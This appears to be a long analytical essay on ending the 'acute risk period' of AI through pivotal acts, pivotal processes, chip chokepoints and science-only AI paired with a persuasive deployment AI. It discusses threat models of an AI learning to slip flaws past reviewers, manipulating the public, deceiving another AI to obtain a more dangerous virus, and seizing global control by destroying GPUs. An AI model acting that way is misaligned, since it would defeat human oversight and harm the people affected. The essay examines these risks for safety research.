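People would also have to decide who sees a demonstration and how much to explain, as Anthropic and OpenAI did when they went to the NSA before going public. A science-only AI could report how much computing power an attack needs, but it would be little help in predicting that a vague warning would frighten bitcoin owners. The officials who wrote the December warning did understand people and had said plainly that there was no immediate and widespread threat, but their warning still caused confusion.

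## Does ending the acute risk period need broad adoption, or can one actor do it?

How much the adoption gap matters for the acute risk period depends on how many people have to act to end it. The private warnings about encryption had to convince only a few officials and companies, whereas a vaccine has to reach millions of people.

If one group could end the acute risk period with a single technology, most of the slow work of diffusion would be unnecessary. This would be unilateral deployment, which means using a technology without the agreement or participation of the people it affects. Otherwise, many developers or governments would have to adopt a safety measure, and a single refusal could make it fail. Suppose six developers could build dangerous AI and each has a 90% chance of adopting the measure. If they decide independently, the chance that all six adopt it is 0.9⁶, or 53%. With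 20 developers, it falls to 12%.

### What would one actor have to do?

In *AGI Ruin* (June 2022), Yudkowsky argues that one group has to use its lead to end the acute risk period by itself, with a pivotal act that prevents anyone else from building a dangerous system. He expects that two years after the first group becomes able to destroy the world with AI, five others will be able to do it too, and that later groups will need less and less computing power. In his view, the leading developers would only delay the danger by holding back, unless progress in both chips and algorithms stopped everywhere.

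His usual example is an AI that destroys all the world's GPUs, the chips used to train AI. He does not recommend this but offers it as a slight overestimate of how drastic a pivotal act would have to be.

Yudkowsky then claims that no act is both weak enough to be safe and strong enough to suffice. People can't stop all dangerous AI projects today, partly because those running them would resist and are about as capable. An AI that could stop these projects would have to do things that people can't work out, and an AI that capable could also kill everyone if its designers had made a mistake. A sponge is very safe, he writes, but it won't prevent another company from destroying the world six months later. The group also couldn't practise destroying the GPUs a thousand times, because other people would notice the first attempt.

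Part of his evidence is that people have looked for a weak pivotal act and nobody has named one. The argument about resistance is better than this evidence, which is not very strong because few people have looked and some of them have been reluctant to discuss their ideas in public, as MIRI was in 2017.

Neither point rules out science-only AI, since its supporters hope it would be very capable with materials and machines, and safer because it knew nothing about people. Yudkowsky once thought that such an AI might manage some pivotal acts. But if he is right about how much power a pivotal act requires, the AI would be extremely dangerous if the restriction ever failed. He also doubts that developers can separate abilities so neatly, and points out that any method of driving red cars also works for blue ones.

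### What could a science-only AI contribute?

Hubinger's *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* gives three ways a safe AI could reduce the risk from other AI. It could show other developers how to build safe systems, help with later alignment research, or give its owners a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that nobody could effectively oppose them. STEM AI might provide that advantage, but it is the only one of his 11 proposals that could not do any alignment work.

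If the advantage were not decisive, Hubinger's fear that STEM AI would make dangerous AI easier to build could come true. Suppose a STEM AI designs a chip that cuts the cost of training a dangerous system from $1 billion to $10 million. Many more organisations could then afford to build one. The STEM AI's owners could keep the design secret, but they would give up large profits by doing so. In this case, rapid adoption of the AI's inventions would make the acute risk period worse.

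Brain emulation is the most concrete suggestion for avoiding this problem. In one version, an AI that cannot model minds in any detail builds a device for scanning human brains and running them as software. Its owners scan 50 researchers and run them at 10,000 times normal speed, so they do a century of work on alignment in less than four days. The researchers might still fail, so this is a pivotal act only if the term includes actions that greatly improve the odds. But it would need very little adoption, because only the 50 researchers would have to agree to be scanned and one organisation could own all the computers.

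An AI that produced only machine-checked proofs would be much safer than one that built brain scanners, but nobody knows of a theorem whose proof would end the acute risk period.

### What Garrabrant and Shah disagreed about

In the 2021 conversation, Garrabrant argued that people might be able to build an extremely capable AI for physics without human models, that it might be safer than the alternatives, and that it might be enough to save the world. He gave the last claim only a small probability, but that was enough for his purpose because he was arguing that researchers should study such systems rather than presenting a plan.

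Shah was slightly more pessimistic about all three claims. He and Garrabrant disagreed more about the alternatives. Shah thought that developers who trained AI with human feedback and supervised it carefully had a good chance of making it much safer, so he saw no reason to switch to a plan that would probably fail. He favoured an approach in which an AI learns from people helped by other AIs, and he considered it more than a hundred times as likely to work as a plan without human models. Garrabrant was dissatisfied with every plan he knew of, so he wanted to keep several open.

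Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, who was in the audience, asked for a plausible story in which an AI that couldn't deal with people solved the problem. Garrabrant had mentioned brain scanning, but said he had no good story based on physics as we know it. He imagined a universe in which solving one mathematical puzzle unlocked unlimited computing power. People there could use a safer method of building AI that would need far too much computing power in ours. He argued that since such a universe is conceivable, whether science is enough depends on which technologies are possible, not on the nature of intelligence. This shows only that the idea of science being enough is not absurd. Shah said he would bet against it, though perhaps not with 99% confidence.

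Ben Pace, who helped run the discussion, disagreed. He thought anyone who invented nuclear weapons in 1800 could have found ways to use such advanced technology strategically, and not only as a weapon. Shah replied that this seemed hard for anyone who wasn't already a big power. Another participant, Joe Collman, asked what would make the world safe afterwards, since a group might take control and still not know how to align AI. Pace suggested a group could gain influence ethically by offering the world enough of value. But this would require bargaining with other people, and a science-only AI would be little help with that.

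The history of nuclear weapons mostly supports Shah and Collman. The United States was already the richest country in the world when it became the only one with atomic bombs in 1945. In mid-1947 it still had only about a dozen. It didn't force or persuade the Soviet Union to stop its own programme, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. American leaders chose not to threaten war over the Soviet programme, so this doesn't prove that a monopoly can never be decisive. But the bomb gave them no way to inspect Soviet laboratories, and a group trying to stop dangerous AI would need to know where people were building it.

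An early commenter on Kumar and Garrabrant's essay argued that an AI without human models cannot foresee how society will respond to a plan. People would have to make the plan themselves and use the AI only for particular "superpowers", such as a new technology. The commenter found it especially hard to imagine this working, but admitted relying on little more than intuition. People can misjudge such responses too. Weeks before the Soviet test, American intelligence still thought 1953 was the most likely date. A science-only AI might have better estimated how fast the Soviet Union could produce plutonium, but it could not have predicted how other governments would react to an ultimatum.

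### Can many institutions share the work?

The AI researcher Andrew Critch accepts that a weak pivotal act is impossible, but in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022) he proposes that many institutions bring about the change together, rather than one actor alone. His example is a worldwide "immune system" of much more secure computers, along with equipment that can physically shut down machines running rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one laboratory imposed it on the world, but a pivotal process if several governments and companies each built part of it in their own territory.

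Critch thinks a shared process would be safer because it would not change the whole world at once. He also expects it to be easier, despite the coordination it requires, because even planning a pivotal act creates problems. Other laboratories that learned of the plan would be frightened and might race to act first. The laboratory planning the act would also have to hire people who were willing to destroy other companies' property and ignore national borders, and its chief executive would have to worry that they might one day turn on the company.

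Yudkowsky replied in the comments that the immune system sounded less frightening than destroying GPUs only because Critch had left it vague. He asked who would monitor every computer in the world and what would happen to countries that refused. These are fair questions, and Critch had said that his example needed many more details. But anyone planning a pivotal act has to answer them too, because a group that acts alone still has to overcome the countries that object, even if it doesn't negotiate with them.

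The term "pivotal act" may have distorted the debate. One reply to *Pivotal acts means something specific* recommends dropping it because it encourages people to think of heroic actions, which are mostly not how people make complex systems safer. The history of smallpox fits this argument, since thousands of people searching for cases did as much as the better vaccine to eradicate the disease. The argument is weaker if the danger arrives within two years of the first capable system.

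Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, describes a mixture of the two approaches in *Nearcast based deployment problem analysis* (2022). He imagines a leading AI company, Magma, about a year from building an AI that could transform the world. Magma has six months to two years to make that AI safer before anyone else is likely to deploy something similar. An international agency tracks other projects and tries to stop dangerous ones.

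At first, Magma works on alignment and security, and makes deals with its competitors, including mergers, to reduce the pressure to race. It shares safety research with careful developers while keeping anything dangerous from careless ones. Once it has a powerful and safe AI, it makes it widely available, in the hope that safe systems will attract most of the money and stay ahead. If this isn't enough, the agency may ask governments to suppress dangerous projects, even by threatening military force.

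Karnofsky says the agency's power comes mainly from its reputation for good advice. He also warns that anyone who approaches a government needs to know it well, or officials may decide to deploy the most advanced AI before their rivals do. The United States reacted to Sputnik in much the same way. Magma therefore needs skilled negotiators as well as good engineers, and it has little time. Moderna's vaccine took 342 days to reach emergency authorisation with a government's full support. A delay that long would use up about half of even the longest lead Karnofsky considers.

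### Would people accept the defences?

Safe AI could also protect the world without stopping other projects, by helping people build defences. Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, doubts that this would be enough. Attacking may be easier than defending, and the defenders may have fewer resources. People may also distrust a helpful AI too much to let it protect them. For example, an army might take years to give an AI full access to its computers, and until then the AI could not repair all their weaknesses. Byrnes considers several extreme measures, including forcibly preventing anyone from building dangerous AI, but doubts that responsible developers would take them.

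The law might be another obstacle. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* points out that an AI that obeys its owners will normally have to obey the law too, since the owners are liable for what it does. A defensive AI might therefore not be allowed to break into a foreign data centre to stop a hostile AI running there. Ignoring the law could turn the public against defensive AI altogether.

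Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, is more hopeful in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). He was responding to a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others in which an AI covers the prairies with factories and then kills nearly everyone with engineered diseases in 2030. Buterin objects that the scenario gives the hostile AI astonishing powers but barely improves everyone else's defences. He argues that if the strongest AI can build those factories by 2030, the second strongest can put sensors, lamps and air filters in buildings.

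He gives some rough numbers. Cleaner air might cut the spread of disease fourfold, near-instant testing threefold and stronger immune systems by half as much again, which makes 18-fold altogether. A person with measles infects about 15 others when nobody is immune, so each case would then infect fewer than one. But these figures assume that everyone adopts the measures. If each measure covered only half of the situations in which people catch the disease, independently of the others, a case would infect

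15 × (½ + ½ × ¼) × (½ + ½ × ⅓) × (½ + ½ × ⅔) ≈ 5

people, and measles would still spread quickly.

Buterin accepts that many of his measures would be unrealistic on a short timescale in today's world, and says his argument is stronger if superhuman AI arrives later. He also lists three conditions: local authorities must control their own physical security, the hostile AI must be unable to hack all of them at once, and it must not control information so completely that nobody wants to defend themselves.

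His reply is a good answer to the assumption that only attackers will get faster, but it is less convincing about consent. A friendly AI would need a landlord's permission to install a filter, while the hostile AI in the scenario builds on the prairies without asking anyone. Frightened people might agree quickly, as governments did during the COVID-19 pandemic, but they would have to believe in the danger before the attack. Buterin's best point is that even partial adoption of defences could deter an attack, because an AI that already had a strong position might not risk one with a high chance of partly failing.

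A science-only AI could design many of the filters and sensors. It would be much less suited to another of Buterin's proposals, a personal AI that protects its user from manipulation, because that requires recognising how people manipulate each other.

### The unilateralist's curse

Suppose that 20 groups could each carry out a pivotal act that would in fact be harmful. All of them mean well, but each has a 5% chance of wrongly judging that the act would be good. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one of them goes ahead is

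1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%.

When any one of several well-meaning actors can do something that affects all of them, it happens more often than it should, because the decision falls to whoever is most optimistic. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. They propose a principle of conformity, which would discourage people from acting alone. For example, groups could discuss the plan first, defer to a common decision, or ask themselves why nobody else has acted.

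New Zealand had a small case of this in 1997. The government refused to let farmers introduce a virus that kills rabbits, which were ruining their pastures. Some farmers illegally brought it in anyway. By the time officials confirmed the virus was in the country, it had spread too far to remove. It killed many rabbits, but the farmers had made an irreversible decision for everyone else.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* replies that the principle of conformity has a poor historical record, and quotes Bostrom and colleagues conceding that the past doesn't clearly support it. Many people who brought about progress acted against the wishes of most of their contemporaries. This is a good objection to applying the principle everywhere, but it is weaker for a pivotal act, because people can usually ignore a reformer or inventor who is wrong, while nobody could reverse a failed attempt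 to seize control of the world's AI.

Requiring everyone's consent has the opposite problem. If the act would be good, each of the 20 groups has a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting it, and all of them must agree, there is a 64% chance that at least one blocks it. The best rule is somewhere in between:

| Groups that must agree, out of 20 | Chance that a harmful act goes ahead | Chance that a good act does not |
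|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | Almost zero |
| 3 | 8% | Almost zero |
| 10 | Almost zero | Almost zero |
| 20 | Almost zero | 64% |

The real benefit of asking more groups would be smaller, because if all 20 relied on the same faulty study, they would tend to make the same mistake. Governments also reject good plans for selfish reasons, and consulting them takes time. Even so, judging by the table, a plan with a few independent supporters seems much safer than one with a single supporter, and much easier to carry out than one that needs everybody.

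### Solar geoengineering and gene drives

Two real technologies come close to letting one actor change the world for everyone. One is solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by putting reflective particles into the stratosphere, as large volcanic eruptions do. In 2018, Wake Smith and Gernot Wagner estimated that a programme would cost about $2.25 billion a year over its first 15 years, which many countries could afford.

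One country could therefore start, but it would have trouble continuing alone. The particles fall out of the stratosphere within a year or two, so the planes would have to keep flying for decades while other governments protested, imposed sanctions or threatened to shoot them down. If the flights stopped suddenly, the planet would warm rapidly. A pivotal act could have the same weakness if its effect wore off. Destroying every GPU, for instance, would end the acute risk period only if nobody could make more.

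International rules on solar geoengineering are weak. In 2010, members of the UN's biodiversity convention agreed that large-scale projects should wait for better science, but the decision isn't binding and the United States isn't a member. In 2024, countries at the UN Environment Assembly could not agree to set up an expert group on the subject. American federal law mainly requires people who try to modify the weather to report it, although Tennessee and Florida have banned geoengineering.

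These rules and the pressure around them have restrained careful researchers more than careless ones. In 2021, a Harvard team called off a balloon flight in Sweden after Indigenous Saami representatives and environmental groups objected, although the flight would only have tested equipment. The next year, the founder of an American start-up, Make Sunsets, released balloons in Mexico without asking anyone. They contained sulphur dioxide, though far too little to affect the climate. Mexico announced a ban in response, and the company moved its launches to the United States.

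A gene drive needs even less cooperation once someone has released it. An animal normally passes a given copy of a gene to half its offspring, but a gene drive copies itself so that nearly all of them inherit it. If a fraction q of the copies of a gene carry a perfect drive that does the animal no harm, the fraction after n generations of random mating is

1 − (1 − q)^(2ⁿ).

The drive goes from 1% to 92% in eight generations. Scientists hope to use drives against the mosquitoes that carry malaria, and in 2018 a team in London reported that a drive had wiped out caged populations within 11 generations. Unlike hybrid corn or mobile phones, a gene drive could spread across a continent without anyone deciding to adopt it.

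Nobody has announced releasing a gene drive in the wild. In 2018, members of the biodiversity convention agreed that any release should follow a case-by-case risk assessment and, where appropriate, the consent of local and Indigenous communities. In 2024, they added voluntary guidance on assessing the risks. The main research group, Target Malaria, spent more than a decade working with villages and regulators in Burkina Faso and released only modified mosquitoes without a gene drive. The government still shut the project down in August 2025, the same month as a release that its biosafety agency had approved.

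So even where one actor could technically go ahead, the most capable scientists have chosen to ask permission, and some have been refused. An AI company with a science-only AI might do the same. Its staff would probably want their government's approval before they changed the world, so they would still have to persuade officials.

### Controlling a chokepoint

A few companies or governments can sometimes decide for everyone because others depend on what they supply. Browser makers did this when they changed how the web encrypts traffic. For AI, the most obvious chokepoint is the supply of advanced chips. Only the Dutch company ASML sells the extreme ultraviolet machines used to make them, and a handful of companies make most of the chips.

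Karnofsky suggests that companies that rent out computing power could favour developers the international agency has endorsed. Chip makers could also let others monitor chips and, in some circumstances, shut them down. Countries might give each other access to these controls, much as the Treaty on Open Skies let them fly over each other's territory. Buterin likewise thinks a treaty on the most advanced hardware is probably the least intrusive and most robust way to slow down risky AI. But he thinks the main danger comes from military-linked projects, which he expects to push hard for an exemption.

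A chokepoint also becomes less effective over time. If better algorithms halve every year the number of chips needed for a dangerous AI, a project that needs 100,000 chips today will need about 3,000 in five years. Inspectors would then have to find much smaller data centres, including some built from chips sold before the rules began. Countries that can't buy the machines also have a strong reason to develop their own, as China is trying to do. Controlling the chips could therefore give alignment researchers more time, but it would probably not end the acute risk period by itself.

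A science-only AI could shorten the useful life of the chokepoint if it discovered more efficient algorithms. The AI's owners would have to decide which problems to give it and which answers to publish.

They would also need agreement from far fewer people than if they had to persuade every developer. In October 2022, the United States restricted exports of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China. Within a year, the Netherlands and Japan, which also make essential equipment, had introduced their own controls. Diplomats had persuaded them without an AI's help. But both countries were American allies, and the controls were aimed at a rival. A treaty that also limited American companies would need China's agreement, and both governments would have to give up a possible lead.

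## If AI that understands people does the deployment, is the safety benefit lost?

A company with a science-only AI could leave deployment to a second AI that understands people. The second AI could draft, explain, negotiate and persuade, so it might close much of the adoption gap. But Kumar and Garrabrant wanted to keep human models out of AI mainly because reviewers can judge such a system's work more independently and because the system is further from being able to manipulate anyone. A second AI with detailed human models could undo both benefits.

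Suppose a science-only AI, the design AI, produces a vaccine against a new virus. A human-facing AI, the deployment AI, then plans the trials, writes the submission to the regulator and runs the public campaign.

### What passes between the two systems

The design AI sends out a vaccine design, laboratory predictions and a list of likely side effects, which contain little about how people think. The messages going back are riskier:

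| Message to the design AI | What it could reveal about people |
|---|---|
| The vaccine must work after one dose | Many people don't return for a second |
| Antibody levels and fevers in the trial | How bodies react, but little about minds |
| Which designs the regulator accepted | What reviewers notice and what they miss |
| Which version the public preferred | What people like and fear |

The regulator's verdicts are the most worrying, because the design AI could learn from them how to please reviewers. If developers only discard a rejected version of the AI and build another, each yes-or-no verdict provides at most one bit of information. Twenty verdicts are far too few to describe how a regulator thinks, but in principle they could pick out one version of the AI from about a million (2²⁰), perhaps one whose flaws reviewers overlook. If developers instead train the AI on thousands of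 past verdicts, it can build a model of the reviewers, and their approval becomes much weaker evidence.

In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant suggest that some safety methods based on human feedback might also work with feedback from an independent algorithm. For example, developers could train the design AI on antibody measurements without ever showing it reviewers' verdicts. They would also have to avoid grading its explanations, because grades reflect what people find convincing. Antibody measurements can mislead too, since a vaccine may produce plenty of antibodies without preventing disease, but they contain no information about reviewers' blind spots.

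### How much paperwork can AI do?

Before testing a drug on people in the United States, a company must send the FDA summaries of its laboratory and animal studies. In *Human-AI Collaboration Increases Efficiency in Regulatory Writing*, Eser, Gozin and colleagues (2025) used a tool based on GPT-4 Turbo to draft these summaries for two drugs that the FDA had already cleared for trials. The drafts took 3.7 and 2.6 hours. Experienced writers estimated that each would take about 100 hours by hand.

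An expert gave the drafts overall quality scores of 70% and 78%. Most of the facts were right, but the toxicology summaries scored 7% and 37% for emphasis because they described methods at length and did not highlight the most important findings. Eser and colleagues found that the drafts consistently left out a mandatory analysis of the dose mixtures. They report no critical errors, although their own examples of critical errors include this omission. Some of the team work for the tool's maker, and the rest for the drug company Takeda.

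McKinsey, a consultancy that worked with the drug company Merck on a similar tool, reports a smaller saving. First drafts of clinical trial reports took 80 hours instead of 180 and had half as many errors. The hours include the time people spent reviewing the drafts, so they are probably a better guide to the real benefit.

Even 97 hours is only about 12 working days for one writer. That matters little when trials take years.

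AI has produced similar savings on paperwork for nuclear reactors. Sinha Roy, Sandhu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis*, used GPT-4o to draft one chapter of a safety analysis for a hypothetical gas-cooled reactor. Safety analysts estimated that starting from the draft would save about half the usual time. They also found that the draft described emergency cooling and boric acid controls that the design didn't have. It gave the reactor's heat output as 600 megawatts, although the test site can hold reactors of at most 20 megawatts. According to the US Department of Energy's *Department of Energy Unleashes AI to Reduce Reactor Licensing Timelines* (2026), another tool turned a safety analysis into a 208-page draft for a licence application in one day, a job that normally takes a team four to six weeks. An expert then checked the draft.

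The regulator still has to read all this. *Overcoming the Regulatory Bottleneck via Agent-to-Agent Protocols* (Dave, Grabaskas and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the applicant's AI and the regulator's AI exchange routine questions and answers directly, while people still make the decisions that matter for safety. It projects that a 42-month review would take 21 months if each side used its own AI separately, and 15 if the two AIs communicated. *AI Application for Accelerating NRC Licensing Reviews* (Dave, 2026) adds that 95% of past exchanges between applicants and the regulator raised no issue that blocked progress. The saving is plausible but only a projection, and part of it may already have happened, because the NRC has finished one review in 14 months since its recent reforms.

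### How persuasive is AI?

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments with 76,977 adults in Britain. Each participant discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 AI models, which tried to change their mind. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared these ratings with those of people who had no such conversation.

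The most persuasive ready-made model, a version of GPT-4o from March 2025, moved opinions by almost 12 points. When the researchers contacted some participants a month after their conversations with GPT-4o, 36 to 42% of the effect remained. A conversation was 41 to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model.

The models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. Of eight strategies, telling the model to use facts and evidence worked best, and each extra checkable claim went with a further 0.3 points of persuasion. Giving the model personal information about the participant added only about 0.4 points. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) reaches a compatible conclusion from a comparison of human persuaders with OpenAI's o3, though with only 184 usable trials. (Theory of mind is the ability to work out what someone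 else knows and wants.)

These results are reassuring about messages tailored to each person's weaknesses, but less so about science-only AI, because they suggest that an AI might not need a detailed model of humans to be persuasive. However, all the models tested had learned from human writing, so the experiments don't show that an AI without that training could persuade people.

The information was often wrong. When Hackenburg and colleagues told the March version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. They estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinions by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who initially disagreed, and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate. Telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive, so the errors seem to be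 a by-product of making so many claims. An honest vaccine campaign might therefore lose little persuasiveness by removing the errors.

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models, most of them newer, on 19,145 people. In one experiment, the chatbots argued that illegal immigrants should qualify for the lower fees that state colleges charge local residents. Talking to a chatbot raised support by 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video. The video lasted a minute at most, whereas a typical chatbot wrote more than 600 words, so some of the advantage may come from the extra time. The researchers measured opinions immediately afterwards. Instructions to use facts made some models more persuasive and OpenAI's less persuasive, so the earlier finding about information doesn't hold for every model.

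Changing an opinion is also easier than getting a child vaccinated. Two trials tested chatbots on parents whose children had not had the vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes almost all cervical cancer. *Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination* (Sehgal, Rai and colleagues, 2025) reports one of them, which assigned 1,297 parents in the United States, Canada and Britain to a short chat with GPT-4o, government health information or nothing. The chatbot was given each parent's main reason for not vaccinating. It raised parents' stated intention to vaccinate, but no more than the government's text did. After 45 days the chatbot's effect had gone, while the text still had a modest one. Neither increased the number of parents who said their child had been vaccinated.

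*A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake* (Hou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports better results from a trial with 2,671 parents in China. Within two weeks, 7.1% of parents with access to a chatbot had booked or obtained the vaccine for their daughters, compared with 1.8% of parents without it. Most of these were bookings, and only 17 girls in the chatbot group had received the vaccine. The chatbot did not make parents more willing to vaccinate, but over 70% were already willing. It probably helped some of them to act, since 49% consulted a health professional about the vaccine, compared with 18% of the other group. Many asked the chatbot about side effects, prices and appointments. The comparison group received only the usual local promotion, so the trial doesn't show that a chatbot is better than a good leaflet.

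### Three ways to divide the work

To compare the options, suppose deploying the new vaccine takes 24 months if people do all the work: 12 waiting for immune responses and side effects, 6 on paperwork and review, and 6 recruiting volunteers and persuading the public. A weaker deployment AI halves the time for paperwork and review. An equally capable one cuts the time for everything except the waiting by two thirds, roughly the saving Dave and colleagues project for reactor reviews.

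| Who does the deployment | Months | Independent audit | Distance from manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 24 | Mostly survives | Survives |
| People with a weaker AI | 21 | Survives if reviewers use the original data | Survives for the design AI only |
| An equally capable AI | 16 | Mostly lost | Lost for the system as a whole |

If people do all the deployment, they can still exaggerate the vaccine's benefits or hide bad results, as drug companies sometimes have. But regulators have long experience catching people who do this. The design AI learns about reviewers only through the requirements and verdicts its developers pass on.

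With a weaker AI, how well the audit works depends on what reviewers read. Suppose that 10% of designs have a hidden flaw, that every good design passes, and that reviewers with the original data catch 90% of the flawed ones. About 1.1% of approved designs are then flawed. If reviewers instead rely on a file from the deployment AI, and its skilful writing lowers the share they catch to 50%, about 5.3% of approved designs are flawed. The design AI's ignorance of people would not prevent this, because the deployment AI would have made the flawed designs look good.

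A model that is weak at science may still be strong at persuasion. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes an experiment in which more capable models were generally better at changing people's minds. But Hackenburg and colleagues made a small model about as persuasive as a much larger version of GPT-4o by training another model to predict which of the small model's replies would be most persuasive. So besides choosing a small deployment AI, developers would have to limit what it does and avoid training it to persuade.

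A deployment AI as capable as the design AI saves the most time, but developers have to make it safe without relying on ignorance of people. If they can do that, they could let it design the vaccine as well. Otherwise, they have given a dangerous system access to an AI that excels at biology. The deployment AI could ask for a more infectious virus and describe the request as a step in testing the vaccine, and the design AI would know too little about people to suspect a lie. Staff could approve every request, but they would have to understand each one, which would slow the work down again.

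### Is the whole as risky as its riskiest part?

A critic could say that any such arrangement loses the benefit. If the design AI has a probability p of causing a catastrophe, the deployment AI has a probability q, and the two are independent, the total risk is

1 − (1 − p)(1 − q).

The total is never less than the larger of p and q. If p is 1% and q is 10%, the total is 10.9%, and even a perfectly safe design AI would reduce it only to 10%. The critic could add that general models already exist. Many of the chatbots in the persuasion experiments were ordinary commercial models, so persuasive AI would still exist if one more AI were built without models of humans.

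But q depends on which deployment AI the company chooses. Even if the design AI were far better at biology than any system today, the deployment AI might be no more capable than models that millions of people already use, in which case it would add little new danger. If q fell to 1%, the total risk would be about 2%. The paperwork studies used GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, which are old models by now, so their results suggest that a modest system could provide much of the benefit. The existence of general models therefore partly helps the case for science-only AI, since nobody has to build a more dangerous one to do the deployment.

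People could also check the deployment AI's claims against the trial data and the design AI's calculations. Hackenburg and colleagues used an AI to rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims, and on a sample its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. In the most persuasive conditions, models made about 22 claims per conversation, six or seven of them inaccurate. A checker that caught 90% of the inaccurate claims would miss fewer than one per conversation, but more than 600,000 over a million conversations.

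Fact-checking also misses messages that mislead without saying anything false. The regulator's file could bury the liver damage on page 900 and still contain only true sentences. The toxicology drafts had a similar fault by accident, with mostly correct facts but very poor emphasis. A campaign could frighten parents using only true stories about sick children. The design AI could confirm the facts, but it would need some understanding of parents to judge whether the message was manipulative.

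### An AI that understands people but has no goals

Scientist AI, proposed by Bengio and his colleagues, could make that judgement. Unlike a science-only AI, it would learn about people, but it would be designed to understand without acting. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* describes one part of the system that generates theories to explain data and another that uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. The system would learn to explain human behaviour instead of imitating it, because an AI that imitates people may also copy their dishonesty or their wish to survive.

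Bengio and his colleagues want to use Scientist AI to help scientists, to support safer research on even smarter AI, and to act as a guardrail on other AI systems. As a guardrail, it would estimate the probability that a proposed action causes harm, and the action would go ahead only if that probability was below a set limit. For the vaccine campaign, it could estimate how likely each message is to mislead parents. The limit would have to account for the campaign's size, because even with a limit of 0.1% per message, 10,000 messages could include about ten misleading ones.

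Scientist AI gives up the protection of not knowing about people and relies on having no goals. If that works, its knowledge of reviewers is less of a problem, because it has no reason to please them. But its users have goals, and one of them could ask it which of 1,000 messages would persuade the most parents, send that one, and repeat this every day. The person and the AI together would then behave much like a persuasive agent.

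Bengio and his colleagues also discuss how the AI itself could develop goals. One precaution they propose is a training objective that doesn't depend on how the AI's answers affect the real world, so training doesn't reward it for influencing events. Bengio founded a nonprofit, LawZero, in June 2025 to develop the idea. The paper lays out a research plan and doesn't test a finished system, so it is weaker evidence than the experiments on persuasion and paperwork.

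### Many narrow services

The engineer Eric Drexler proposed dividing the work much further in a 2019 report on what he called comprehensive AI services. He argued that AI could become superhuman at almost every task without anyone building a single agent with long-term goals. Instead, people would use many services, each with a limited task, and some would develop new services. One service might design the vaccine, another plan the trial, a third translate leaflets and a fourth look for mistakes. Some services could model people, for example by predicting what they would approve of, but the service designing the vaccine wouldn't need to.

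Separate services can check each other, provided they don't all make the same mistakes. If five independent checkers each miss 20% of flawed designs, all five will miss about one flawed design in 3,000. If the five are copies of one model and share its blind spots, they will all miss the same 20%. A company that built all its services from one general model could easily end up with checkers that share blind spots.

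Drexler's services would also need people to divide up the work and carry results from one service to the next. Each handover takes time, and some information gets lost. A company in a hurry would be tempted to let one general agent manage all the services. That agent would need to understand people, and it could also use the design AI's abilities.
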